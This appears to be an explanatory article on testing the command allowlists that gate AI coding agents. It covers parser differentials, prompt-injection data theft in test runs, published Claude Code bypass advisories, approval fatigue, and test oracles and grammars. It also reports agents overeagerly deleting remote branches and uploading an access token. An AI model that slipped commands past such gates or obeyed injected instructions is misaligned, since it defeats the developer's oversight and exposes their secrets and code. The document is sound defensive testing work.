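# Testing whether command allowlists for AI coding agents permit dangerous commands

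## What does a command allowlist do, and how can it fail?

A command allowlist is a list of commands that an AI coding agent may run on a developer's computer without prior approval. A coding agent is a program built around a large language model. The developer describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The surrounding program carries out the action and gives the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

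Many of these actions go through the shell (Bash on most Linux machines), the program that takes a line of text such as `ls notes` and starts the software that the line names. Nearly every tool a programmer uses has a shell command, so an agent with a shell can do most of what a programmer can do at a keyboard, including causing damage. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper proposing a more restrictive design for coding agents, points out that an unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's version history or install packages with the user's privileges.

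Agents therefore commonly have a *command gate*, the mechanism that decides whether a proposed command runs, goes to a person for approval, or is blocked. The *checker* is the part of the gate that parses the command text and compares it with the rules. Testing an allowlist means looking for commands that the checker approves but should have stopped.

### Allow, ask and deny

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of the rules developers write for their agents, describes the usual gate as three lists. The denylist holds commands the agent must never run, and the allowlist holds commands it may run freely. The "ask" list is usually just the commands that are on neither of the other two. These go to an evaluator, which is normally the user but in some newer products is a second language model. Sending a command to a person or another judge is called *escalation*.

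Rules can conflict, so a gate needs an order of precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies every command for `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, therefore also blocks an `aws` command that a narrower rule allows. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex applies the strictest decision among all the rules that match a command. In both products, an allow rule never overrides a prohibition. The Claude Code program enforces its rules regardless of the model's instructions, so telling the model to avoid a command changes what it tries but not what the gate permits.

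Allowlists exist to speed up an agent's work. OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that it lets common benign commands run without approval so that Codex can move quickly through ordinary engineering work. An allow rule in Codex also lets the command run outside the sandbox, the operating-system restriction on which files and network addresses a program can touch. Allowing the wrong command can therefore remove both the approval step and the sandbox.

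Some allowlist rules come from the tool rather than the user. Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and some forms of `git`. Users cannot edit that set, but they can add ask or deny rules on top of it. Claude Code also adds allow rules when a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". The working allowlist on a given machine combines all these rules, and quite possibly nobody has read it in full.

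### Why a proposed command may be dangerous

An agent can do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness and lists three other reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake about how far the effects will reach, a model pursuing a goal of its own (which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice), and prompt injection.

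Prompt injection matters most for testing because it means an attacker can influence the commands that the allowlist checks. The attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this weakness arises because language models do not distinguish instructions from data. It calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

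A coding agent reads a lot of text that strangers can write. *Authority Is Not a String* lists the places in an ordinary project where an instruction could appear: the README, instruction files the agent loads automatically, reusable prompt templates called skills, source code comments, and the output of commands the agent has already run.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing code in 20 real open-source repositories and gave Codex (running GPT-5.4) four everyday jobs in them. They counted an attack as successful when a dummy server received a secret they had left on the machine. Across 1,920 runs, the attack worked 45.5% of the time when the job was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to install and build the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Adding security instructions to the agent's context made it warn the user more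 often but did not reliably reduce successful thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

Those percentages describe whole agents and can't be read as failure rates for command gates, because Zhu and colleagues left permission settings out of the benchmark. In the test-running job, the malicious code was in a test file or reachable from one. The agent only needed to issue the normal test command, which is the sort of command people put on an allowlist.

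Chen and Lin use a harsher model for the gate itself, in which an attacker has no shell on the machine but can dictate the commands that the agent proposes and knows every rule in the gate. The second assumption is reasonable because projects often store these rules in the same repository as the code. The model treats everything upstream of the gate as untrusted and assumes that the shell and the programs it starts will execute whatever the gate admits. In *ParseGap*, a preprint on testing the gates of real agents, Li (2026) also gives the attacker control of the files, links and scripts inside the project folder, but trusts the system's own programs and the settings outside that folder. Under these assumptions, a tester need not ask whether a sensible agent would propose a given command.

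### One command, read twice

As an example, a toy allowlist has three entries: `ls` (list files), `cat` (print a file) and `wc` (count lines and words), each allowed with any arguments. The list is meant to enforce a *written policy*, a statement of what its authors meant to permit, precise enough to test against. Under this policy, the agent may list, read and count the lines of any file inside the project folder, but it may not write anything or start any other program.

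Suppose the agent proposes `wc -l notes/*.txt`, which counts the lines in every text file in the folder `notes`. The gate deals with it in four steps:

1. **Parse.** The checker looks for separators that would join several commands together and finds none. It splits the single command into three words: `wc`, `-l` and `notes/*.txt`.
2. **Match.** It compares those words with the rules, and the entry for `wc` fits.
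3. **Decide.** No deny or ask rule applies, so the verdict is "allow".
4. **Hand over.** The gate passes the original line of text to the shell.

The shell then starts again from the beginning. *Shell Operation*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, lists the steps in order. Bash first breaks the text into words and operators, called *tokens*, following the rules for quotation marks. It parses the tokens into simple and compound commands. It then performs expansions, replacing certain notations with what they stand for. Here, `notes/*.txt` becomes the names of the matching files, say `notes/monday.txt` and `notes/tuesday.txt`. Next, it carries out any redirections, such as instructions to send output to a file, but this line has none. Finally, it starts `wc` with the option `-l` and the two file names.

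So the checker approved a command with two arguments and the computer ran one with three. The difference is harmless here, but it arose because the shell didn't use the words the checker had examined. It received the raw text and parsed it separately. Li calls this arrangement a parse-then-shell gate and found it in all eight production agents he studied, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. Their checkers use various parsers, some borrowed and some written by hand, but none uses Bash's own parser. A *parser differential* occurs when the checker and the shell split the same text into different commands or words.

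Expansion is also hard to check because its result depends on the state of the machine and isn't in the command's text. Claude Code lets `wc` run with a wildcard, on the grounds that every option `wc` has is read-only. It asks the user before running `find` or `sort` with an unquoted wildcard, because these programs have options that write or delete, and a file in the folder might have a name that looks like such an option. Codex splits a line into separate commands only when the line consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If the line contains a wildcard, a redirection or a variable, Codex treats the entire script as one unit. A Codex rule allowing `wc` would therefore fail to match the harmless line above.

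Both vendors' tools are more cautious when the checker cannot fully interpret a command. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. These safeguards help when the checker detects that it cannot handle a command, but not when it misparses one without detecting an error.

### Permitted, accepted, safe

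"The allowlist let through something dangerous" can describe two quite different faults, and separating them takes three sets of commands:

- $P$, the commands that the written policy permits;
- $C$, the commands that the checker accepts;
- $S$, the commands that are safe, meaning that the developer would be content with everything they do on this machine in its present state.

Ideally $C$ would equal $P$, and $P$ would lie inside $S$. To see how these conditions can fail, suppose the toy checker compares only the first word of the text with the list. In the table, `&&` means "and then, if that worked", `touch` creates an empty file (standing in for any unwanted write), `date` prints the date, and `.env` is a settings file in which many projects keep passwords.

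| Proposed command | In $P$ | In $C$ | In $S$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `wc -l notes/*.txt` | yes | yes | yes | correct approval |
| `ls && touch marker.txt` | no | yes | no | false allow |
| `ls && date` | no | yes | yes | false allow, harmless |
| `/bin/ls notes` | yes | no | yes | needless escalation |
| `cat .env` | yes | yes | no, if it holds a password | policy error |

A *false allow* is a command that the checker approves although the written policy forbids it or its effects. It comes from an implementation error, in which the checker accepts commands that the policy does not, so $C \setminus P$ (everything in $C$ that is not in $P$) has members. The `date` example is a harmless false allow, but it is useful to find because the same flaw also admits `touch`. In a policy error, by contrast, $P \setminus S$ has members. The checker worked as intended when it approved `cat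 .env`, but the password still ended up in the model's context, where a later command could send it elsewhere.

Every unsafe command that gets through belongs to exactly one of these groups:

$$C \setminus S = \big((C \setminus P) \setminus S\big) \;\cup\; \big((C \cap P) \setminus S\big)$$

Comparing the checker with the written policy can expose only the first part of the right-hand side. Finding the second part requires examining the policy itself, no matter how many commands a tester tries. One of Claude Code's documented precautions illustrates the reasoning required. Claude Code asks before running `cd` into a different folder followed by a `git` command, even when each half counts as read-only, because `git` can execute scripts in the new folder.

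Whether a mistaken approval counts as a false allow or a policy error depends on what we treat as the policy. Suppose a team wants read-only access and adds a program to the allowlist, not knowing that one of its options writes files. If the policy is "read-only", approving that option is a false allow, even if the parsing was correct. If the only written policy is the list itself, the same approval is a policy error. This is a good practical reason to state the policy separately from the rules.

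### Both errors in published advisories

Claude Code has had both kinds of failure. Anthropic has fixed the three cases described here, and each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

CVE-2025-55284 looks like a policy error. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, says the default list of "safe" commands was too broad. An attacker could get the agent to read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. The entry mentions no parsing fault. It lists version 1.0.4 as the fix, and Anthropic has since forced everyone on a version before 1.0.24 to update.

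The other two are implementation errors. OSV's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025) attributes CVE-2025-58764 to a command parsing error that allowed an untrusted command to run without the confirmation prompt. Version 1.0.105 fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes errors in how Claude Code parsed word separation and one-letter options. These errors defeated the check that a command was read-only and allowed arbitrary code to run. Version 1.0.93 fixed them.

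This sorting is based on only a sentence or so of description per case. "Overly broad" could conceivably describe a rule that turned out wider than intended, which would put the first case in the other category. According to all three descriptions, reliable exploitation requires the ability to put untrusted content into the model's context, as in the poisoned README example.

Bypasses of this kind are common. Li counted 171 published advisories about ways around shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026, after removing duplicates. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, and the other 113 concern a single open-source agent, OpenClaw. This split doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than the other ten together, because the counts also depend on where researchers look and what maintainers publish, and one careful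 audit can produce dozens of advisories. The total is better evidence that the problem recurs across products, as Li also found when testing eight agents. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a survey by the security company Adversa AI, which named the flaw GuardFall and attributed it to differences between how command filters inspect text and how Bash interprets it.

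### Why "ask" is a weak fallback

When a gate cannot tell whether a command is safe, it can always prompt the user for approval. If people reviewed each request carefully, this would solve nearly all the problems above, but Chen and Lin doubt that they do. They cite a figure of 93% for how often users approve requests, and conclude that the ask list largely becomes a second allowlist. They then treat the denylist as the gate's main protection, although most of the denylists they examined were incomplete.

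The 93% comes from Anthropic's page on auto mode, the feature that replaces most prompts with a classifier (a language model that judges each action). The page gives no sample size, period or breakdown by type of command. The figure alone is not enough to support Chen and Lin's argument, because if 93 in 100 requests were for harmless commands, a user who approved only those would have made no mistakes.

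Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides better evidence. The approval rate has risen to 97%, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently capable of refusing. Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

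The exact number is open to doubt. Anthropic published it in a post promoting auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at stake. A developer whose commands could damage a production database might well pay more attention. But even if the catch rate tripled, most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

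Agents sometimes run in scripts and overnight jobs, with nobody there to approve a command. Li notes that OpenCode, an open-source agent, turns "ask" into "allow" when it runs unattended.

Prompts may also lead users to loosen their own allowlists. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for a whole language interpreter, such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. An interpreter can run any program it is given, so Anthropic regards the interpreter rules as essentially the same as allowing everything. In its earlier post, Anthropic wrote that many users set up these broad rules for convenience while approving commands manually, though the figures don't prove that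 tiresome prompts were the cause. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

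## How can a test tell that a command was wrongly allowed?

Recording whether a checker answers allow, ask or deny to a command is easy, but knowing which answer is right is harder. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an *oracle* is any procedure that supplies the right answer for a test input. A person can work out the answers one at a time for the toy allowlist above (`ls`, `cat` and `wc`, for reading inside the project folder only), but testing thousands of generated commands requires an automated oracle.

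A *negative test* is a command that the checker must not approve, so "ask" and "deny" both pass and only "allow" fails. A suite also needs commands that the checker should approve, because a checker that denies every command passes every negative test. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026), a study of Jing's own experimental gate, therefore includes at least one such command in every suite of deliberately broken inputs.

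A test can determine whether a command should have been allowed by using a person's labels, the way a generator built the command, a comparison between related commands, or a record of the command's effects when run. Each of these methods, called oracles, misses some wrong approvals that another would catch.

### Examples labelled by hand

Each rule in a Codex rule file can include two lists of labelled examples, `match` for commands the rule should match and `not_match` for commands it should not. OpenAI calls these "inline unit tests". Codex checks them whenever it loads the rules, so whoever writes a rule can find a badly written pattern before the rule takes effect.

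These examples test whether a command matches one rule's pattern, not whether the gate would allow it. OpenAI's sample rule covers `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. Its `not_match` example is the same command with an option in the middle. That version is no more dangerous, and it fails to match only because the words no longer start in the required order. A different rule could still approve it. To test the rules together, OpenAI provides `codex execpolicy check`, which takes a command and one or more rule files and prints the resulting decision. Neither the examples nor this check runs the command, so neither can show that an approved program writes a file.

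Labels can also be wrong, especially when testers reuse a suite built for another purpose. Jing had 313 test cases from a Windows benchmark and found Linux spellings for 216 of them. In 30 of these, the gate approved something that the old label appeared to forbid, although he had predicted no such cases. He then sorted the 30 by cause:

- In 11 cases, the attack was inside a document or script, and the Linux version contained only a command that referred to it.
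- In 10, the two systems protected files differently, by name on Windows and by location in Jing's gate.
- In 9, the translation had mistakenly moved a protected file into the folder where the agent was free to work.

Only the 10 in the middle could be blind spots in the gate, so a published count of "30 false allows" would mostly have reflected the test suite rather than the gate.

*Ajar* (2026), a paper that measures how much unneeded privilege agent defences allow, deals with this by recording where each label came from. Its fixed rule labels an action ALLOW if the task needs it and DENY if its effect falls outside the task. The benchmark that supplies the tasks can confirm these labels in only two situations. It confirms DENY when the action is a planted attack that succeeds when run. It confirms ALLOW when the action is a write from the reference solution and the rest of the solution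 still completes the task afterwards. Task completion alone can never confirm a DENY, since an agent may finish the task and also do something forbidden.

### GitHub's fifteen required tests

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* is a draft standard for the parser behind shell permissions in the Copilot SDK, a kit for building agents on GitHub's Copilot. It covers three functions. A splitter cuts a line into segments at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks. An extractor finds the command name in a segment. A pipeline function applies both and returns a list of names without duplicates. The permission code then compares those names with its rules.

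The minimum test suite has 15 tests. The table lists them in condensed form, with toy inputs added as illustrations.

| Function | Required behaviour | Toy input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | cut at every separator | `ls notes && wc -l a.txt` | two segments |
| Splitter | no cut inside single quotes | `cat 'a;b.txt'` | one segment |
| Splitter | no cut inside double quotes | `cat "a;b.txt"` | one segment |
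| Splitter | no cut inside `$( )`, which inserts a command's output | `wc -l $(ls; ls notes)` | one segment |
| Extractor | return an ordinary first word | `ls notes` | `ls` |
| Extractor | skip environment settings at the start | `LC_ALL=C ls notes` | `ls` |
| Extractor | return nothing if a redirection comes first | `< a.txt` | none |
| Extractor | continue past words like `do`, stop at words like `done` | `do ls`; `done` | `ls`; none |
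| Extractor | skip `!`, `{` and `}` | `! ls notes` | `ls` |
| Pipeline | split, then extract from each segment | `ls; wc -l a.txt && cat a.txt` | `ls`, `wc`, `cat` |
| Pipeline | ignore segments that yield no name | `for f in a b; do ls; done` | `ls` |
| Pipeline | list a repeated name once, in its first position | `ls; wc -l a.txt; ls notes` | `ls`, `wc` |
| Pipeline | return an empty list for blank or non-text input | (blank) | empty list |
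| Robustness | do not crash on an unclosed quote | `cat 'a.txt` | any normal return |
| Robustness | do not crash on an unclosed `$(` | `wc -l $(ls` | any normal return |

None of the 15 tests has allow, ask or deny as its expected result. GitHub separately requires tests of what the permission code does with the names, but these aren't among the 15. A parser could therefore pass all 15 tests even if the permission code makes the wrong decision.

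GitHub requires the permission code to refuse a command when the parser finds no names, unless the full text exactly matches a rule. Jing discovered that his own gate had failed in a similar situation. When a command was too malformed to parse, the gate lost the error message and continued with an empty list, so it had no arguments to reject. He changed the gate to refuse such commands.

GitHub's team based the draft on the production parser's behaviour and its existing tests. This makes it a *regression suite*, which records how a program behaves now so that testers notice if a later version behaves differently. If the parser gave a wrong answer at the time, that may now be the expected answer. GitHub wants the test cases in versioned data files so that implementations in different programming languages run the same ones. It requires its team to revalidate the files whenever the parser or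 the specification changes.

A regression suite can also start from known failures. Li collected the demonstration commands from 34 published advisories and replayed them against current checkers. Old attacks make good tests because a later change can reintroduce a vulnerability that the vendor had fixed.

Test cases can also disappear by accident. In one of Jing's tables, the column separator clashed with a `|` in a test command, and the row disappeared. Until he noticed, none of his tables contained a piped command.

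### Labels that come from the generator

Fifteen tests cover very few of the ways quotation marks, operators and nesting can combine, so GitHub also asks for tests generated from a model of the splitter. The splitter is always in one of four states: at the top level, inside single quotes, inside double quotes, or inside `$( )` at some nesting depth. An operator splits the line only at the top level.

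For example, the generator might produce `wc -l 'a;b.txt' ; ls`. The model starts at the top level and enters the single-quote state at the first quotation mark. The first semicolon comes in that state, so it doesn't end a segment. The second quotation mark returns the model to the top level, where the next semicolon does end a segment. The expected answer is two segments with the command names `wc` and `ls`, and the generator produces this answer before any checker runs.

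The two possible mistakes here have different consequences. A checker that misses the quotation marks gets three segments and probably escalates needlessly, asking the user about a nonexistent program called `b.txt'`. A checker that misses only the closing quotation mark gets one segment, finds `wc` at the front, and never examines `ls`. If the last command were `touch marker.txt` instead of `ls`, the same mistake would cause a false allow.

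GitHub tells testers to generate sequences that cover every state and every transition between states, including combinations that a person might not think of. The answers are only as accurate as the model, and Bash has more kinds of quoting and nesting than four states can represent. GitHub doesn't claim to define a full shell parser. If the model and the checker contain the same mistake about Bash, the tests will pass despite it.

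Felici, Pozzi and Furia (2024), in *ShellFuzzer*, used generators with built-in answers to look for bugs in shells themselves. They start from a difficulty with the obvious oracle, which is to call a test a failure whenever the shell prints an error message. If the script was valid, a syntax error message means that the shell has a bug, but if the script was broken, the same message means that the shell works. The oracle therefore has to know which kind of script it is dealing with. They solved this with three generators, each tied to one expected behaviour:

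| Generator | What it produces | Expected behaviour of the shell |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | scripts that follow the POSIX standard for shells | exit code 0 and no syntax error message |
| $I$ | scripts from a grammar with deliberate errors | an exit code other than 0, and an error message |
| $M_I$ | valid scripts with nested conditions, which a random change then breaks | an exit code other than 0, and an error message |

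An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, and 0 conventionally means success. In one example, $M_I$ deletes the word `do` from a valid loop, so a correct shell must report an error.

The researchers ran the generators on mksh, the default shell on Android, in three 12-hour sessions. They got more than 200,000 alerts, and grouping those with the same symptoms left 11. They inspected the 11 by hand and judged 8 to be real faults, and mksh's maintainers confirmed 7.

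Most of the three false alarms came from generators producing scripts that didn't match their guaranteed labels. In one case, $M_I$ removed most of a conditional block but left its closing word, `fi`, directly after an `echo` command. The script was supposed to be broken, but the shell correctly accepted it because `fi` was now just text for `echo` to print. When the researchers ran the generators separately, only 1 of the 4 distinct alerts from $M_I$ was a real fault, compared with 7 of 8 from $I$. These numbers are small, but they suggest that breaking a valid script at random is a less reliable way to guarantee a label than writing the errors into the grammar.

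The unconfirmed fault came from a disagreement about whether the `shift` command should accept `-0`. POSIX says that `shift` takes an unsigned number, so a shell should reject `-0`, but the maintainers of mksh declined to make it do so because Unix shells have traditionally accepted it. Someone testing a command gate has to label commands by what the shell actually does, because the agent's commands will run in whatever shell is on the machine. A label based on the standard is wrong wherever that shell departs from it.

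Testers can apply the same method to allowlists by generating commands that are certain to lie outside the permitted set and expecting "ask" or "deny" every time. Felici and colleagues use "invalid" to mean that a script has broken syntax, but here it means that the policy forbids a command. The toy policy forbids `ls && touch marker.txt`, so the toy checker must stop it even though its syntax is valid.

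### Comparing verdicts on related commands

Sometimes a tester knows how the verdicts on two commands should relate without knowing the right verdict for either. For example, `ls notes` and `ls  notes` (with an extra space) should get the same verdict, so if they don't, at least one verdict is wrong. Testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. They can use it to generate many tests from one command, whether or not they know the right verdict for that command.

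GitHub lists six relations for its parser. The first five describe changes that should leave the extracted command names (or the number of segments) unchanged. For example, whitespace invariance means that adding or removing space around an operator doesn't change the names. The tester has to use spaces and tabs for this, since a line break is itself a separator. Quoted-operator shielding means that an operator inside quotation marks doesn't create a new segment. The last relation is that malformed input should not crash the parser.

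The verdict on a command can change even when the names the checker extracts from it stay the same. The table applies each of the five changes to a toy command. In every row, the checker should extract the same names before and after the change.

| Change | Before | After | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove spaces around an operator | `ls && wc -l a.txt` | `ls&&wc -l a.txt` | no |
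| put an operator inside quotes | `cat a.txt` | `cat 'a;b.txt'` | no |
| repeat a command | `ls notes` | `ls notes; ls notes` | no |
| add an environment setting | `ls notes` | `LC_ALL=C ls notes` | depends on the setting |
| redirect the output to a file | `ls notes` | `ls notes > marker.txt` | yes, to "ask" or "deny" |

In the last row, both commands have the name `ls`, but the first only reads and the second creates a file. A tester who turned GitHub's relation into "adding a redirection never changes the verdict" would require a false allow. The environment setting `LC_ALL=C` is a milder case because it only affects things like language and sorting order, but other settings can make a program do something quite different. According to Li, when the checker and the shell agree on how to split a command, forbidden effects come from redirections, environment settings and the program's own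 arguments.

GitHub's security section warns against this confusion, stating that the parser's output "MUST NOT be treated as proof of command safety". It describes three misuses: approving a command merely because the parser returned a name, approving it when the parser returned nothing, and skipping the allowlist checks because the parser found a single command with no operators. The third is a mistake because how simple a command is to parse has no bearing on what it does.

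Jing based his test relations on what commands do instead of their names. Six of his test tables, with 78 rows in total, apply two rules. Commands written differently must get the same verdict if they have the same effect, and a command written the same way must get different verdicts when its effect differs. A toy test of the first rule could compare `cat notes/monday.txt` with `cat ./notes/monday.txt`, which read the same file. A test of the second could run `cat notes/today.txt` twice, first with `today.txt` as an ordinary file and then as a link to a file outside the project. Under the toy policy, the checker should approve only the first run. A checker that uses only the command's text will fail because it gives both runs the same verdict.

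A checker that is consistently wrong can still satisfy a relation. The careless toy checker that reads only the first word wrongly approves `ls && touch marker.txt` with or without the spaces, so it passes the whitespace test. Relations work best alongside at least a few commands whose right answers the tester knows independently.

### Watching what the command does

The most direct way to learn whether a command does something forbidden is to run it somewhere harmless and check its effects. Li built ParseGap on this idea. An *active input* is a command that produces at least one forbidden effect when a real shell runs it. A violation occurs when a gate allows an active input.

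To write this as a formula, let $\mathrm{Eff}(s, \sigma)$ be the set of effects that Bash produces when it runs command $s$ without a sandbox on a machine in state $\sigma$. The state includes the project folder, the files outside it and the environment settings. Let $F_\Pi$ be the effects that policy $\Pi$ forbids, and $\delta_G(s)$ the verdict of gate $G$. Then

$$G \text{ commits a violation on } s \iff \mathrm{Eff}(s,\sigma) \cap F_\Pi \neq \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ \delta_G(s) = \text{allow}.$$

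This works only if the policy describes effects. Li's main policy is read-only. It allows 18 programs for inspecting files (including `ls`, `cat` and `wc`), six read-only `git` subcommands, and restricted forms of `find` and `sed`. It forbids starting any other program or making any lasting change to a file.

A single test goes as follows:

1. ParseGap passes the command's text to the vendor's own checker, without modifying or rewriting it, and records the verdict.
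2. In a Linux container with no network connection, it resets the project folder to a known state.
3. It runs the same text there with GNU Bash 5.2.
4. During the run, a tool called `strace` records every program that successfully starts, including programs that other programs start.
5. Afterwards, ParseGap compares the files with their earlier state. Inside the project folder, it uses SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file's contents change. It also checks two locations outside the folder.
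6. If it finds a forbidden effect and the verdict was "allow", it reports a violation.

The trace and the file comparison detect different effects. When `ls && date` runs, no file changes, but the trace contains `date`, which isn't on the allowlist. When `cat notes/monday.txt > marker.txt` runs, the trace contains only `cat`, which is allowed. The shell itself creates `marker.txt`, so only the file comparison detects it. The tester doesn't need to work out how Bash parses either command, because Bash does the parsing. Both commands count as active, even though the first is harmless.

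### Why inert commands don't count

A generator that alters commands at random will produce some that do nothing forbidden. Bash may reject them as malformed, or a condition in them may not hold. For example, if the project has no folder called `missing`, then `ls missing && touch marker.txt` never runs `touch`, because `ls` fails.

Li removes inert commands before calculating any failure rate. Of 3,000 mutated commands, 2,685 proved active and 315 did not. Even one of the 34 commands from published advisories was inert in his container.

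Including inert commands in the total can change the failure rate even if the checker handles active commands the same way. Suppose a checker approves 537 of the 2,685 active commands, a failure rate of 20%. Adding the 315 inert commands to the total would lower the rate to 17.9% (537 of 3,000) if the checker refused them all. It would raise the rate to 28.4% (852 of 3,000) if the checker approved them all and the tester counted each approval as a failure.

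Excluding inert commands can hide real checker errors. Approving `ls missing && touch marker.txt` is one, because the command would cause harm on any machine that has a folder called `missing`. Whether an input is active depends on the state $\sigma$ as well as the text, and a single run tests only one state. A tester with time could keep the inert commands and retry them in a differently arranged folder.

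Li used only the read-only policy to determine which inputs were active, then used the same inputs to test checkers configured with two other sets of rules. Those results show how often a checker approves commands that would break the read-only rules, which isn't quite the same as how often it approves commands that break its own rules.

### Effects that the monitors miss

An effect oracle can detect only the effects it monitors. Li's setup doesn't count reading a file outside the project as a violation, and it doesn't cover attacks that only use up the machine's resources. Under the toy policy, `cat ../diary.txt` is forbidden because the file is outside the project folder. ParseGap's monitors would record an allowed program and no changed files, so they would classify the command as inert.

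Chen and Lin detect whether a command reads a file by putting a freshly generated marker, called a canary token, in the file before the run. If the token appears in the command's output, the command has read the file and printed it. They check six other operations similarly, including deleting a file and changing its permissions. For permissions, they always request a setting that differs from the original, because otherwise a command that did nothing would pass the check.

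Their checks ignore warnings and exit codes, while Felici and colleagues check both. Felici and colleagues are testing the shell, so the exit code could itself be wrong. Ignoring it makes sense when testing a gate, because a command can print a password before it ends with an error.

Chen and Lin's method covers only the file system, because network connections would require simulated servers. It also doesn't treat starting a program as an effect, whereas ParseGap's trace does. A tester concerned about both secrets and unwanted programs would need to combine the two methods and add a check for network activity.

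Jing tested his file comparison by laying out a tree of decoy files and recording its state before and after each run. The comparison was unreliable in 3 of 117 runs (2.6%). This happened when a command created a new file and gave it a second name during the run. Because the new file was not in the snapshot taken before the run, the comparison couldn't always attribute the change to the command.

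A worse failure destroyed 47 rows of test results. Jing kept the results log in a folder that the test commands could write to, and one of them emptied the log. The monitor didn't cover that folder, so the log recorded the command as having done nothing.

When tests run commands for real, one test can also spoil the next. In one of Jing's sessions, a fixed table of 61 cases that had all passed before showed two false allows, and a separate test recorded a forbidden command as having got through. An earlier run without the gate had deleted some decoy files, and Jing's reset procedure had not fully rebuilt the test environment. He first blamed the gate, but once he restored the environment, all 61 cases passed again and the other failure disappeared.

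Because of problems like these, Jing compares the label written in advance, the change in the files and the log of the run, and reports an outcome only when all three agree. When they disagree, he suspects the test command first, then the environment, and the gate last. This order seems sensible for a researcher trying to avoid false alarms, but a vendor deciding whether to ship a release might prefer to start with the gate.

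### Testing the oracle

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) argues that the oracle is the one part of an agent benchmark that the benchmark itself never tests. To test it, the paper deliberately introduces seven kinds of defect into the oracle, one at a time, and checks whether the audit detects each one. One defective version changes the environment and never restores it, another restores it only after a successful run, and a third always reports a pass. The unmodified oracle serves as a control, to check that the audit doesn't report a defect when there is none.

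The paper is about benchmarks for whole agents, but a tester can apply the idea to a command gate with a few lines of shell. With the toy policy, the tester replaces the checker with one that approves everything, then runs `touch marker.txt`. The file comparison should report a new file, and the trace should report a forbidden program. Only the trace should flag `date`, and neither check should flag `ls notes`. If a final `ls` lists `marker.txt`, the reset between runs isn't working.

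## How does a grammar produce commands that must be rejected?

To generate commands that a checker must not approve, a tester first needs an exact description of the commands it may approve. A grammar can provide one. The toy policy from here on is smaller and stricter than the earlier one, and five rules define all of it:

```
Line → Cmd
Line → Cmd && Line
Cmd  → ls PATH
Cmd  → cat PATH
Cmd  → git status
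```

A line is either a single command, or a command followed by `&&` and another line. A command lists one path, prints one file, or runs `git status`, which shows the files that have changed since the last recorded version. `PATH` stands for the name of any one file or folder inside the project, such as `notes` or `a.txt`. The policy forbids everything these rules cannot produce, including `wc`, all options and wildcards, and `ls` with no path.

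### Deriving permitted commands

Rules of this kind make up a *context-free grammar*, so called because a rule can replace its left-hand symbol regardless of what surrounds it. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016), which uses grammars to validate network messages, gives the standard definition. A grammar has a finite set of variables (here `Line` and `Cmd`), an alphabet $\Sigma$ of symbols that appear in the finished text (here the six tokens `ls`, `cat`, `git`, `status`, `PATH` and `&&`), a start variable (`Line`), and a finite set of rules.

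A *derivation* begins with the start variable and applies one rule at a time until only tokens remain:

```
Line ⇒ Cmd && Line
     ⇒ git status && Line
     ⇒ git status && Cmd
     ⇒ git status && cat PATH
```

Putting a file name in place of `PATH` gives `git status && cat a.txt`. The *language* of the grammar is the set of all token sequences that some derivation can reach:

$$L = \{\, w \in \Sigma^* \mid \text{Line} \Rightarrow^* w \,\}$$

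Here $\Sigma^*$ means all finite sequences of tokens, and $\Rightarrow^*$ means any number of steps. The toy policy permits a line exactly when its tokens form a member of $L$, which precisely defines the permitted set $P$ from the first section. Checking a command against the policy is therefore a membership problem.

The toy language has 3 token sequences with one command, 9 with two and 27 with three. There is no longest sequence, because a line can always continue with another `&&`, so testers need a criterion for when to stop. The simplest is *rule coverage*, which requires the tests to use every grammar rule at least once. The single line `ls notes && cat a.txt && git status` achieves this for the toy grammar.

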